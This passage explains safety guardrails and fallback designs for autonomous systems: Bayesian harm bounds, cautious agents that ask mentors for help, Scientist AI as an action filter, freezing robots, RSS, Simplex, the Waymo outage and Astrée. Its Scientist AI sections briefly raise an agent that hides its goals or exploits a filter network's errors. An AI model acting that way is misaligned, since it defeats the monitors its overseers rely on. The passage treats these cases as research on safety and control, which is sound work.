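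- **A rule for independent data** uses the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. It was about as restrictive as the α rule with a low α, although its assumptions don't hold in this game.

At a C of 0.1, even the cheat exploded often, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The prior explains why a low α was so restrictive. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. With an α that low, the guardrail keeps every theory at the first step and evaluates each arm under the theory in which all of that arm's features add to the reward. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends and the agent learns nothing more.

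When Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose arms at random with no blocking, a large α usually gave too low an estimate for arms with a true risk of 50%. Across all arms, the estimate was still at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem promises, because of the less dangerous arms. A larger α might therefore look safe in practice, so anyone auditing such a guardrail should check its estimates on dangerous actions separately.

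Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and nobody has bounded how much this reduces usefulness. They also list computation as a problem. Finding which theories to keep is much harder than estimating the weights, and if a neural network does the estimating, the agent proposing actions may learn to exploit the network's errors.

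### A pessimist with a mentor

For overcaution, they suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already analysed an idealised agent of this kind. At each step it does the following:

1. Take the likeliest world models until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior weight.
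2. Find the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models. That reward is the *pessimistic value*.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculate what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. Let the mentor choose the action if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

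Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking for help goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, although heads earns twice as much as tails, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, so an operator can't use them to predict how long the agent will need help.

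Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take the true world model and make a copy in which all reward stops forever once some event E occurs. Until E occurs, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can lower the copy's weight relative to the original. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models in step 1, and any action that causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that it ever causes E first is at most

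(1 − β) / (prior weight of the copy)

The guardrail is overcautious because of theories that no evidence can remove. Here the same kind of theory provides the safety, and the mentor supplies the missing evidence. Suppose the delivery robot has never crossed a tram line. One of its models predicts that it will receive no more reward after crossing, so it asks for help, even though nobody has told it which events are bad. A remote operator drives it across. Its rewards continue as usual, which refutes the model, and the robot can cross by itself next time.

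The theorem's drawback is that it applies to good and bad novelties alike. If the prior favours simple models, a β high enough to prevent a catastrophe also prevents harmless events that are about as easy to describe, unless the mentor causes them first. This is tolerable for a delivery robot that can learn from a human driver, but it could remove most of the value of a system meant to find drugs that no chemist would think of.

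β must also be extremely close to 1. If the copy's prior weight is one in a million, keeping the chance of causing E below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make all the decisions at first can raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over. If the copy's weight rises with it to one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 is enough. Such a period would also help the guardrail, because a larger prior on the true theory permits a larger α. But the agent as defined requires far too much computation for any rich collection of models, so it can only guide the design of practical systems.

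### What it costs to keep asking

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in similar ones, with a loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the situations. Their approach does not use Bayesian weights.

Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss has decided which of two actions is right in each section. A wrong action adds a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. An agent that meets a million situations and asks about 1,000 of them has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections.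 It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The coin tosses make this hopeless because the mentor's behaviour in one section reveals nothing about the next. If the mentor instead follows a policy from a class simple enough to learn, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm makes both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero as the number of steps grows. It predicts the mentor's action and follows the prediction only if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks for help. Wrong predictions become rare as the algorithm learns, and the similarity test limits the harm from those that remain.

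An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward when some mistakes are permanent. Its example is a choice between two untried actions, one leading to heaven forever and the other to hell. An agent can't safely learn which is which by trying one, but it can find out by asking a single question.

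The 2025 work also identifies a weakness in earlier performance guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's. Those guarantees compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current state. An agent trapped in a disastrous state can therefore meet the guarantee, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. The 2025 work instead compares the agent with a mentor who made every decision from the same starting point, and proves that the average loss per step still goes to zero.

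The bound on how often the agent asks for help can shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps at which it asks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T steps. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n. Their agent begins with no data, and they expect that starting with recorded data would help a lot. A delivery company, for example, could use records of journeys that human operators drove.

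The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do. If a street looks the same to the robot's camera whether or not the nearby school has just let out, the robot won't ask for help when it most needs it. The proofs also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy no matter how many questions the agent asks, but a tired human reviewer may not.

### Scientist AI

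Both the guardrail and the pessimistic agent need posterior weights that nobody can compute exactly for a rich set of theories. LawZero, a nonprofit whose research Bengio leads, wants to train a neural network to approximate them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using this system, called Scientist AI, to filter every action of a separate, less trustworthy agent. The paper leaves open whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals, and suggests that stronger guarantees would require constraining the agent's own design.

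A filter is of little use if it has goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and proposes increasing the first while limiting the other two. Two features of the training are meant to achieve this. First, the training data records ordinary text as "someone wrote that X", which separates whether X is true from what people say about it. Second, the training does not reward the network for the effects of its answers on the world.

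Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group the possible predictors by how well they score in training. The chance of getting a dangerous one is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that the share is small because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which few random predictors would produce, and that the factor is small because training never rewards such underestimates. Both arguments rest on plausibility, and the figures are only illustrative.

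For someone setting the degree of pessimism, the limits of this result matter more than the bound. The result covers predictors that are in effect steering towards harm, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computation, so a predictor that has never encountered running children could satisfy the bound. It also doesn't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. Bengio and colleagues prove that the network will rarely be confident where the ideal posterior isn't, but their proof assumes enough computation and holds only on average over the questions the network receives.

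The 2026 guardrail also differs from the 2024 one in using a single probability of harm, which approximates the weighted average over theories, instead of the worst case over the plausible theories. In the pavement example, this would let the robot crawl where a low α stopped it, but the 2024 guarantee no longer applies. The 2026 threshold, also called α but a different quantity from the 2024 α, limits how much an answer may raise the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer. A limit that allows a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 also allows a rise from 1% to about 9%, so an operator using it should add an absolute limit for situations that are already dangerous.

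### Caution across a million models

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that the Bayesian part of this programme adds much to an ordinary ensemble of neural networks. Posterior weights depend on the prior. If the prior is the one implicit in training neural networks, the most likely theories will tend to share trained networks' mistakes. If another prior would be better, developers could train ordinary networks to match it. Greenblatt also thinks that a system that had to be cautious across a million models could never do anything.

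Joar Skalse, one of the researchers behind the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replies that neural networks often make confident mistakes in unfamiliar conditions because they don't keep track of every pattern that fits their data. A network meant to recognise types of tank, for example, may learn to tell night from day instead. Skalse says that ensembles haven't helped much with this in practice. He agrees that a Bayesian learner should behave much like a very large ensemble with the same prior, but says it might need less computation or make guarantees easier to prove. He concedes that these advantages are speculative until someone has a concrete algorithm.

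They also disagree about where the difficulty lies. Greenblatt puts nearly all of it in finding out whether a model's predictions imply harm, since a model can contain that information without reporting it. Skalse suggests training a model to predict directly the quantities that a definition of harm needs. Greenblatt's answer is that people can supply the right labels only for cases they can judge, and the model may not generalise correctly to the rest. The 2026 work on Scientist AI has the network reason in explicit statements that people can inspect, which its developers regard as a partial solution. (Whether any such model could tell safe code from an attack is a further dispute, for later.)

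Skalse responds to the point about the million models by arguing that theories can differ in detail and still agree on what matters. For example, if someone picks a building at random, each particular floor plan has a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door.

Whether this rescues the guardrail depends on which version is used. Suppose a million theories have equal weight and all but one predict that an action is safe. The average puts the risk at one in a million at most, so the action probably passes, as Skalse would expect. The α rule keeps the dissenting theory, as Greenblatt fears. The true theory's prior is one in a million, so 99% confidence requires an α below 10⁻⁸, and the dissenting theory's weight is a hundred times too large for the rule to drop it. If that theory predicts a 1% chance of harm from the action, about 460 harmless trials would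 remove it. If it predicts harm only in situations that have never occurred, it can't be removed until a mentor has entered those situations.

The number of theories therefore matters less than the prior weight of the true one and whether evidence can distinguish it from the others. Weighting by evidence helps little with a thousand networks trained on the same log, since they all fit it about equally well. It can help much more with a short list of theories that people have written for a particular site, where a week of supervised driving may rule some of them out.

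## Acting when no action can be proved safe

If a guardrail keeps a theory that predicts harm at every speed, the delivery robot has no permitted move and stands still. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe this problem in robots moving through crowds and call it the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes needless detours.

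### Robots that freeze in crowds

The problem appears when a model predicts each pedestrian separately. Suppose people are scattered at random over a floor, one for every two square metres on average, and the model assumes each can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. After one second each person could be anywhere in a circle of about 7 m², and together the circles cover about 97% of the floor. A robot that has to stay out of every circle has almost nowhere to go.

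Trautman and Krause found that the freezing had little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty, which suggests that better individual predictions would not prevent it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) argues that even a robot given everybody's exact path would still choose highly evasive manoeuvres. Suppose a row of people walks towards the robot with half a metre between neighbours, and the robot needs 80 cm. A perfect forecast of their present paths shows only gaps that are too narrow, but two of them would each step 15 cm aside for the robot, as people do for one another. The forecast is correct only for a pavement without a robot, so the robot needs a forecast that includes how people will respond to it.

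The cure is to predict the robot and the people together. In the version that Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) describe in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, the model first gives the robot and each person a probability distribution over whole paths. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they leave, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. Combinations of paths with near-collisions become very unlikely, so most of the probability goes to combinations in which everyone gives way a little. The robot finds the most likely combination, takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

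Trautman and colleagues tried this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross 6 m of floor among customers who had no instructions. They collected 488 runs over about three months. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was getting out of the way, an operator stopped it, and the run counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
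| Predicts everyone together, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts everyone together, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner that assumed no cooperation was the most dangerous of the three. It had trouble finding a path through the middle of the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid collisions.

A simpler planner drove straight ahead and slowed down for anyone it might hit. It was always safe by design, but it made no progress in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre, because it stopped and waited for them to thin out. The best joint planner was nearly as fast as a person with a remote control at most densities. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, the planners in the table all failed consistently. (An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot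 throughout, which probably changed how the crowd behaved.)

Joint prediction gets the robot moving by assigning low probability to worlds in which people don't make way. But people who are looking at their phones or running after a ball may not make way, and one customer in the cafeteria kept moving to stay directly in front of the robot as it turned. Trautman and colleagues concede that their prediction of people's behaviour is presumably untrue. A safety proof that relied on it would fail when it was most needed, whenever somebody didn't cooperate.

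The joint model could be used to choose a path while a separate, sound check determines whether the robot may move, but in a dense crowd that check would freeze the robot again. With its brakes and half-second reaction time, the delivery robot needs about a metre of clearance from people who may walk at 1.5 m/s, even when it moves at only 0.3 m/s. At one person per square metre, the nearest person is typically half a metre away. Cutting the reaction time to 0.05 s would reduce the clearance needed to about 0.2 m. The operator could also change the specification so that a gentle bump doesn't count as harm. For a light, slow robot, either change seems better than assuming cooperation, because engineers can measure a reaction time or the force of a bump, but they can't test whether every passer-by will step aside.

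The robot can also avoid getting trapped in the first place. *Frozone* (2020) does this in crowds of up to one person per square metre. It identifies the pedestrians who are likely to trap the robot and steers away from the area they are about to fill. This makes freezing rarer without assuming that pedestrians cooperate, but avoiding it completely in denser crowds remains difficult.

### Assuming that other drivers are reasonable

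Human drivers would freeze too if they allowed for everything others might do. The law requires only reasonable care. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), the model that contains the car-following rule from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, expresses this duty mathematically. It guards against the worst case that can reasonably be expected instead of the worst that is physically possible. A car must keep its distance, and it must not cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is poor and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

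Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a stricter reading of the law, under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust. This reading repeats the freezing robot's assumption, and a car that followed it would block traffic.

RSS aims to guarantee that the car never *causes* an accident. If all road users followed the rules, there would be no accidents from bad driving decisions. But a reckless driver can still hit the car and injure a passenger, so the harm budget has to include accidents the car isn't to blame for. RSS also uses "sound" to mean that the model agrees with how people interpret the law, and a model that is sound in this sense can still leave out behaviour that really happens.

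The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 is based on the same idea. It lists the assumptions that a safety model should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but it doesn't set the numbers, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose.

The full formula for the safe following distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

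or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most.

If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 m. The last column below assumes that all cars are 5 m long and keep exactly the minimum distance.

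| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 36 m | 2,610 |
| 8 m/s² | 55 m | 1,800 |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m | 1,510 |
| unlimited | 111 m | 930 |

Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 lets 45% more cars through. But if the front car then brakes at 8 and the rear car does the worst that the formula allows, they collide at about 14 m/s. If the rear car instead holds its speed for the half second and also brakes at 8, it stops with 21 m to spare. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the rear car's worst response time, acceleration and braking all occur together. A regulator who relaxes B should know how much of the remaining margin comes from these other parameters.

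A faster response increases the flow without ruling out anything the front car might do. With B at 8 and ρ cut to 0.1 s, the distance falls to 38 m and a lane carries about 2,510 cars an hour. *Traffic model by braking capability and response time* (2015), which used a different rule, similarly found that response times of around a tenth of a second allowed a considerable flow while the model's safety condition still held.

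*SEIDM* (2026), a study of another car-following rule, varied the car's risk tolerance. From the lowest setting to the highest, traffic rose from 925 to 1,244 vehicles an hour, while the time cars spent in emergency braking fell from 31.6 to 16.7 seconds because they braked more abruptly. Average peak braking stayed within the range allowed by an international standard. These results show how much comfort is lost as traffic increases, but abrupt braking is only an indirect sign of how many more collisions to expect.

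The formula itself can also give a distance that is too short. Its proof assumes that the rear car may brake less hard than the front car. Suppose a robotic car that always brakes at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s², both travelling at 30 m/s. The car needs less room to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car closes in by almost 3 m before its better brakes take effect, so at that distance it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) adds a separate calculation for such collisions.

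### Keeping a verified controller in reserve

RSS lets any software drive a car while the car's distance is safe, including software that nobody could verify. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that each rule consists of a condition, such as a safe distance, and a *proper response* that the car must be ready to carry out if the condition fails.

Engineers had used this arrangement long before RSS. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s under the name *Simplex*. It has three parts: a capable main controller that nobody has proved safe, a monitor, and a simple *fallback controller* that engineers have verified in advance. It works like this:

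1. Before deployment, engineers work out the *recoverable set*. This contains every state from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on, whatever disturbances the model permits.
2. In each control cycle, the monitor calculates every state that the main controller's next action could lead to by the end of the cycle.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the action goes ahead. If any is not, the fallback controller takes over.

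As with an invariant set, checking one cycle is enough, because from a recoverable state either the main controller's action leads to another recoverable state or the fallback controller takes over while it can still bring the system to a safe state. This works only if a safe state is always reachable and the fallback controller can keep the system there.

Even under the sprinter model, an unproven controller would drive in 80 of the delivery robot's 100 logged decisions, and the brakes would take over in the other 20. That share depends on the fallback controller as well as the model. To avoid an obstacle at 30 m/s, a car whose fallback controller can only brake at 5 m/s² needs 90 m. If the fallback controller can also move the car 2 m sideways, at up to 4 m/s², the car needs about 42 m, provided the lane beside it is certain to be empty. Improving the fallback controller can therefore let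 the unproven controller drive more often without making the world model any less pessimistic.

Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA lists this arrangement among the systems the programme hopes to certify. It would certify the main controller, monitor and backup controller as one system, for performance as well as safety. That seems wise, because a system that never leaves its fallback mode meets any safety specification that allows standing still. The thesis also proposes run-time monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the world model. If they conflict with it, the recoverable set may be wrong too, and the system should fall back earlier.

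A main controller strongly optimized for reward tends to operate at the edge of the recoverable set, where it can gain the last bit of performance. A small modelling error does the most damage there, so the edge needs its own margin. The monitor should also return control to the main controller only once the system is well inside the set, or the two controllers may alternate several times a second.

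The arrangement does not protect against an action that is harmful as soon as it is complete. Once a machine has sent a dangerous DNA sequence to a customer, for example, no controller can return to a safe state. The verifier has to verify that such an action is itself safe before the machine takes it.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

For vehicles, the fallback is usually to stop. Whether that is safe depends on where the vehicle stops, for how long, and how many others are doing the same.

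On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. One passenger was a minute from home when his car stopped at a crowded junction. He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, then gave up and walked.

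According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and at 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service.

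Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. Waymo points out that not all of the stops were at dark signals, and that some were due to ordinary congestion.

For the rest, someone had to fetch the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals. It also reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power failure.

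Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at one broken light, but it fails when a single cause makes hundreds of cars ask at once. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If 25 arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. (These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo declined to give the city the ratio of remote workers to cars.) The cars also got in one another's way. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school's centre for internet and society, such a jam may clear only if particular cars move first, which is hard to arrange for a system that treats each car as independent.

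Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It can mark a region as having lost power, so that cars there request confirmation less often at dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in requests now also triggers an alert.

Marking the region is a good change because it adds a fact to the model instead of raising the risk that people have to bear. But it still removes a check. Waymo's two accounts leave out how often the remote workers used to answer "no", which would show how useful the check was.

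In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might cut the connection to the remote workers as well as disable the traffic lights, and a fallback that relies on those workers would then fail when every car needed it.

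Waiting is also not always a stable state. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. A model that leaves out the battery would classify a stationary car as safe forever.

In November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis were too bold in some situations and too cautious in others. California barred them from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic. A week later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Making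 the cars more cautious in general would probably have caused more jams, while making them bolder would have caused more incursions. Waymo's next recall was a software update for two specific situations, closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

Unlike a car, an aircraft can't stop mid-journey, and a controller that balances a power grid can't repeat its last command for long while demand changes. Systems like these need a fallback controller that keeps working, and engineers have to verify it over the whole time it may have to run.

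### What to do with a rejected action

When the verifier rejects every useful action, the system needs a procedure that somebody wrote beforehand. A reasonable one goes from the steps that give up the least safety to the one that gives up the most:

1. Work out how long the fallback will remain available. The next three steps have to finish before then, and if they don't, the fallback starts without waiting for anyone.
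2. Gather information. Find the possibility that caused the rejection and look for an observation that would rule it out. If the robot can't see behind a parked van, it can edge to where it has a view, as long as that movement passes the check.
3. Narrow the task. Go more slowly, take another street, or deliver to the front gate instead of the door. Smaller versions of an action often pass when the full version doesn't.
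4. Ask a person, provided that the person knows something the system doesn't and can answer in time. The system should know how long the queue is and treat a long one as no answer.
5. Fall back to a state whose own danger someone has estimated for this place and this length of time. For a car, that usually means the kerb and not the middle of a junction, so the car shouldn't enter a junction unless it can also leave.
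6. Accept a stated risk, but only if falling back is more dangerous than acting. Someone with the authority to do so should have set the limit in advance, the risk should count against the harm budget, and the permission should end when the situation does.

The sixth step is easy to get wrong because the two risks often come from different kinds of calculation. Suppose the verifier can show only that crossing a dark junction has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, while the engineers' best guess for stopping there is 1 in 10,000. The first number is a pessimistic bound and the second is not, so they don't show that stopping is ten times safer. If an equally pessimistic bound for stopping were 1 in 200, because an ambulance might be stuck behind the car, the bounds would favour crossing.

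## Refining the model where it rejects safe actions

When a model bounds the risk of crossing a dark junction at 1 in 1,000, the crossing may be dangerous, or the model may be too coarse to tell safe crossings from dangerous ones. If the model is too coarse, adding the right detail lets every car cross whenever crossing is safe, without adding risk for anyone, whereas permission to accept the risk lets one car cross once. Finding that detail is hard, because a model that includes every detail is usually too large to check.

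### Splitting only what caused the false danger

Chip designers worked on this problem in the 1990s. A coarse model puts many detailed states into one group, and it allows a step between two groups if any member of the first can move to any member of the second. That keeps the model sound, but it also allows sequences of steps that no real run could take. For example, if a model of a traffic light merges green and yellow into a single "go" state, the light in the model can stay at "go" forever.

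In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, described an automatic way to remove such false dangers. Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a closed gate, and its controller always slows it to 0.5 m/s before it comes within a metre. The coarse model ignores speed and has three groups: far from the gate, near it and touching it. The "near" group contains three kinds of detailed state:

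| State within a metre of the gate | Can the robot get into it? | Can it lead to a collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving at 0.5 m/s or less | yes | no |
| Moving at 2 m/s | no | yes |
| Reversing | no | no |

The method then works like this:

1. Verify the coarse model. The verifier finds a path from far to near to touching. The model allows the last step because a robot at 2 m/s could take it.
2. Replay that path in the detailed model. From all the states in which the robot can start, work out which "near" states it can reach, and then which "touching" states it can reach from those. Here it reaches only the first row of the table and gets no further, so the danger is false. If the replay had got as far as a collision, the danger would be real and the method would stop and report it.
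3. Split the group where the replay got stuck, so that the states the robot can reach are no longer in the same group as the states that lead to a collision.
4. Verify again. No step leads from "near and slow" to a collision, so the action passes.

The split can't hide a real danger, because the new model still allows every step possible from any detailed state. It also adds very little detail, since the model still leaves out the robot's speed far from the gate and the battery everywhere.

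The reversing state could go into either new group. When there are many such states, finding the split that creates the fewest groups is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues put them all with the dangerous states. They tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia chip with about 500 registers, which two leading tools had failed to verify. After three refinements, the method found a bug that nobody had noticed.

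### When the loop doesn't end

If the detailed model has finitely many states, the loop has to end, because a group with one state can't be split. In the worst case, it ends only after rebuilding the entire detailed model. With infinitely many states, it may never end.

Suppose the robot locks one compartment for each parcel it loads and unlocks one for each parcel it delivers, and the model sets no limit on the number of parcels. The specification requires that no compartment stay locked once the robot is empty. If the coarse model records only whether the number of parcels and the number of locked compartments are zero, the verifier reports a false danger in which the robot loads one parcel, delivers it and still has a locked compartment. Adding a group for "exactly one parcel and one lock" removes that path, but the verifier then finds the same danger with two parcels, and then with three.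 Adding the fact that the two numbers are always equal would end the refinement loop at once, but no single false danger reveals that fact.

Replaying a danger also requires a detailed model that is more trustworthy than the coarse one. For a chip or a program, the design itself can serve as that model, but nobody has such a model of a pedestrian. If the verifier reports that a child may run out from behind a parked van, engineers could drive past the van a thousand times without meeting a child, but that would only show that the event is rare, so they couldn't dismiss the danger.

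They can still check the part of the scenario that concerns the robot. For example, the robot may fail to stop for the child only because the model allows the robot's sealed parcel to change weight during the trip, as in the earlier ramp example. If the robot stops in time when the parcel keeps either weight throughout, requiring a constant weight removes the rejection while keeping the child in the model.

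### Astrée on Airbus flight-control software

Astrée is a program that checks whether C software can have run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. It is sound, so it reports every possible error of this kind, but it also raises false alarms about impossible ones, which are its false rejections. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* says that general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) says that even at a 5% rate, clearing the false alarms by hand for a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

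Blanchet and colleagues first refined the analyser on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that practically every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost information, and extended the analyser to track the kind of fact it was missing. One repair often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms. On their main target, a 132,000-line program, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. In November 2003, Astrée proved the flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors with no false alarms, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

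Several features of this software made that possible:

- A tool had generated most of the code from control engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns kept recurring.
- The whole program is one loop that reads the sensors, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick.
- It never requests memory while running, and no function calls itself.
- Users can declare the range of each sensor and the largest number of ticks in a run.

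The limit on ticks makes it possible to bound values that could otherwise grow indefinitely. In *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues give an example in which rounding errors may multiply a value by up to 1.00000012 at every tick. Because this factor is above 1, no bound holds forever. But the example's settings limit a run to 3.6 million ticks, during which a value of 20 can grow to at most 30.7. Limiting the run is reasonable for an aircraft because every flight ends.

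The repairs took human insight. The software contains many digital filters, whose stored values rotate and shrink slightly with each tick. If the analyser encloses these values in a box, a corner of the rotated box always sticks out of the original, which is the wrapping effect again. An ellipse of the right shape contains its own rotated copy. Cousot and colleagues point out that automatic refinement would have to invent the ellipse, and the algorithms for computing with it, from a finite list of failed boxes, which is a larger version of the problem with the parcels and locks.

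More detail also slows the analysis, so Astrée tracks certain relations only within packs of about four variables. On the main program it created 2,600 packs, of which 400 improved the result. Keeping only those, and their equivalents in later versions of the program, cut the running time from 100 minutes to 40.

Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée* how Airbus engineers who weren't experts in program analysis reduced the alarms on another control program, of about 200,000 lines. The tool initially raised 467 alarms. Astrée's developers added an option that made it extrapolate the ranges of variables less hastily, which left 327. The Airbus engineers then set it to analyse each segment of an interpolation table separately, which left 11. These last 2% of alarms still needed checking, because one was a real danger, a division by zero if two hardware inputs were both zero.

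Delmas and Souyris give another reason to investigate every alarm. After reporting a possible error, Astrée considers only the runs in which that error didn't happen, so if the error is real, Astrée may miss other errors. A verifier for a world model has the same weakness if it flags a danger and then continues the proof as if that danger won't occur. They also warn that any change to the program can make the analysis imprecise again, so this kind of precision has to be maintained.

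Removing false alarms is harder when a program has many parts that can interrupt one another. Miné, in *AstréeA*, describes a version of the Astrée analyser for avionics software with about a dozen concurrent tasks and more than 1.5 million lines. Specialising the analyser for this software reduced the alarms from tens of thousands to about a thousand. Some of the gain came from assuming that the tasks share a single processor core and obey strict priorities. That was true of the target systems, but the proof would no longer apply if the software ran on several cores. Pedestrians on a pavement offer far fewer regularities to exploit than software that a tool generates from a diagram.

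### Fewer alerts and fewer collisions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots comply.

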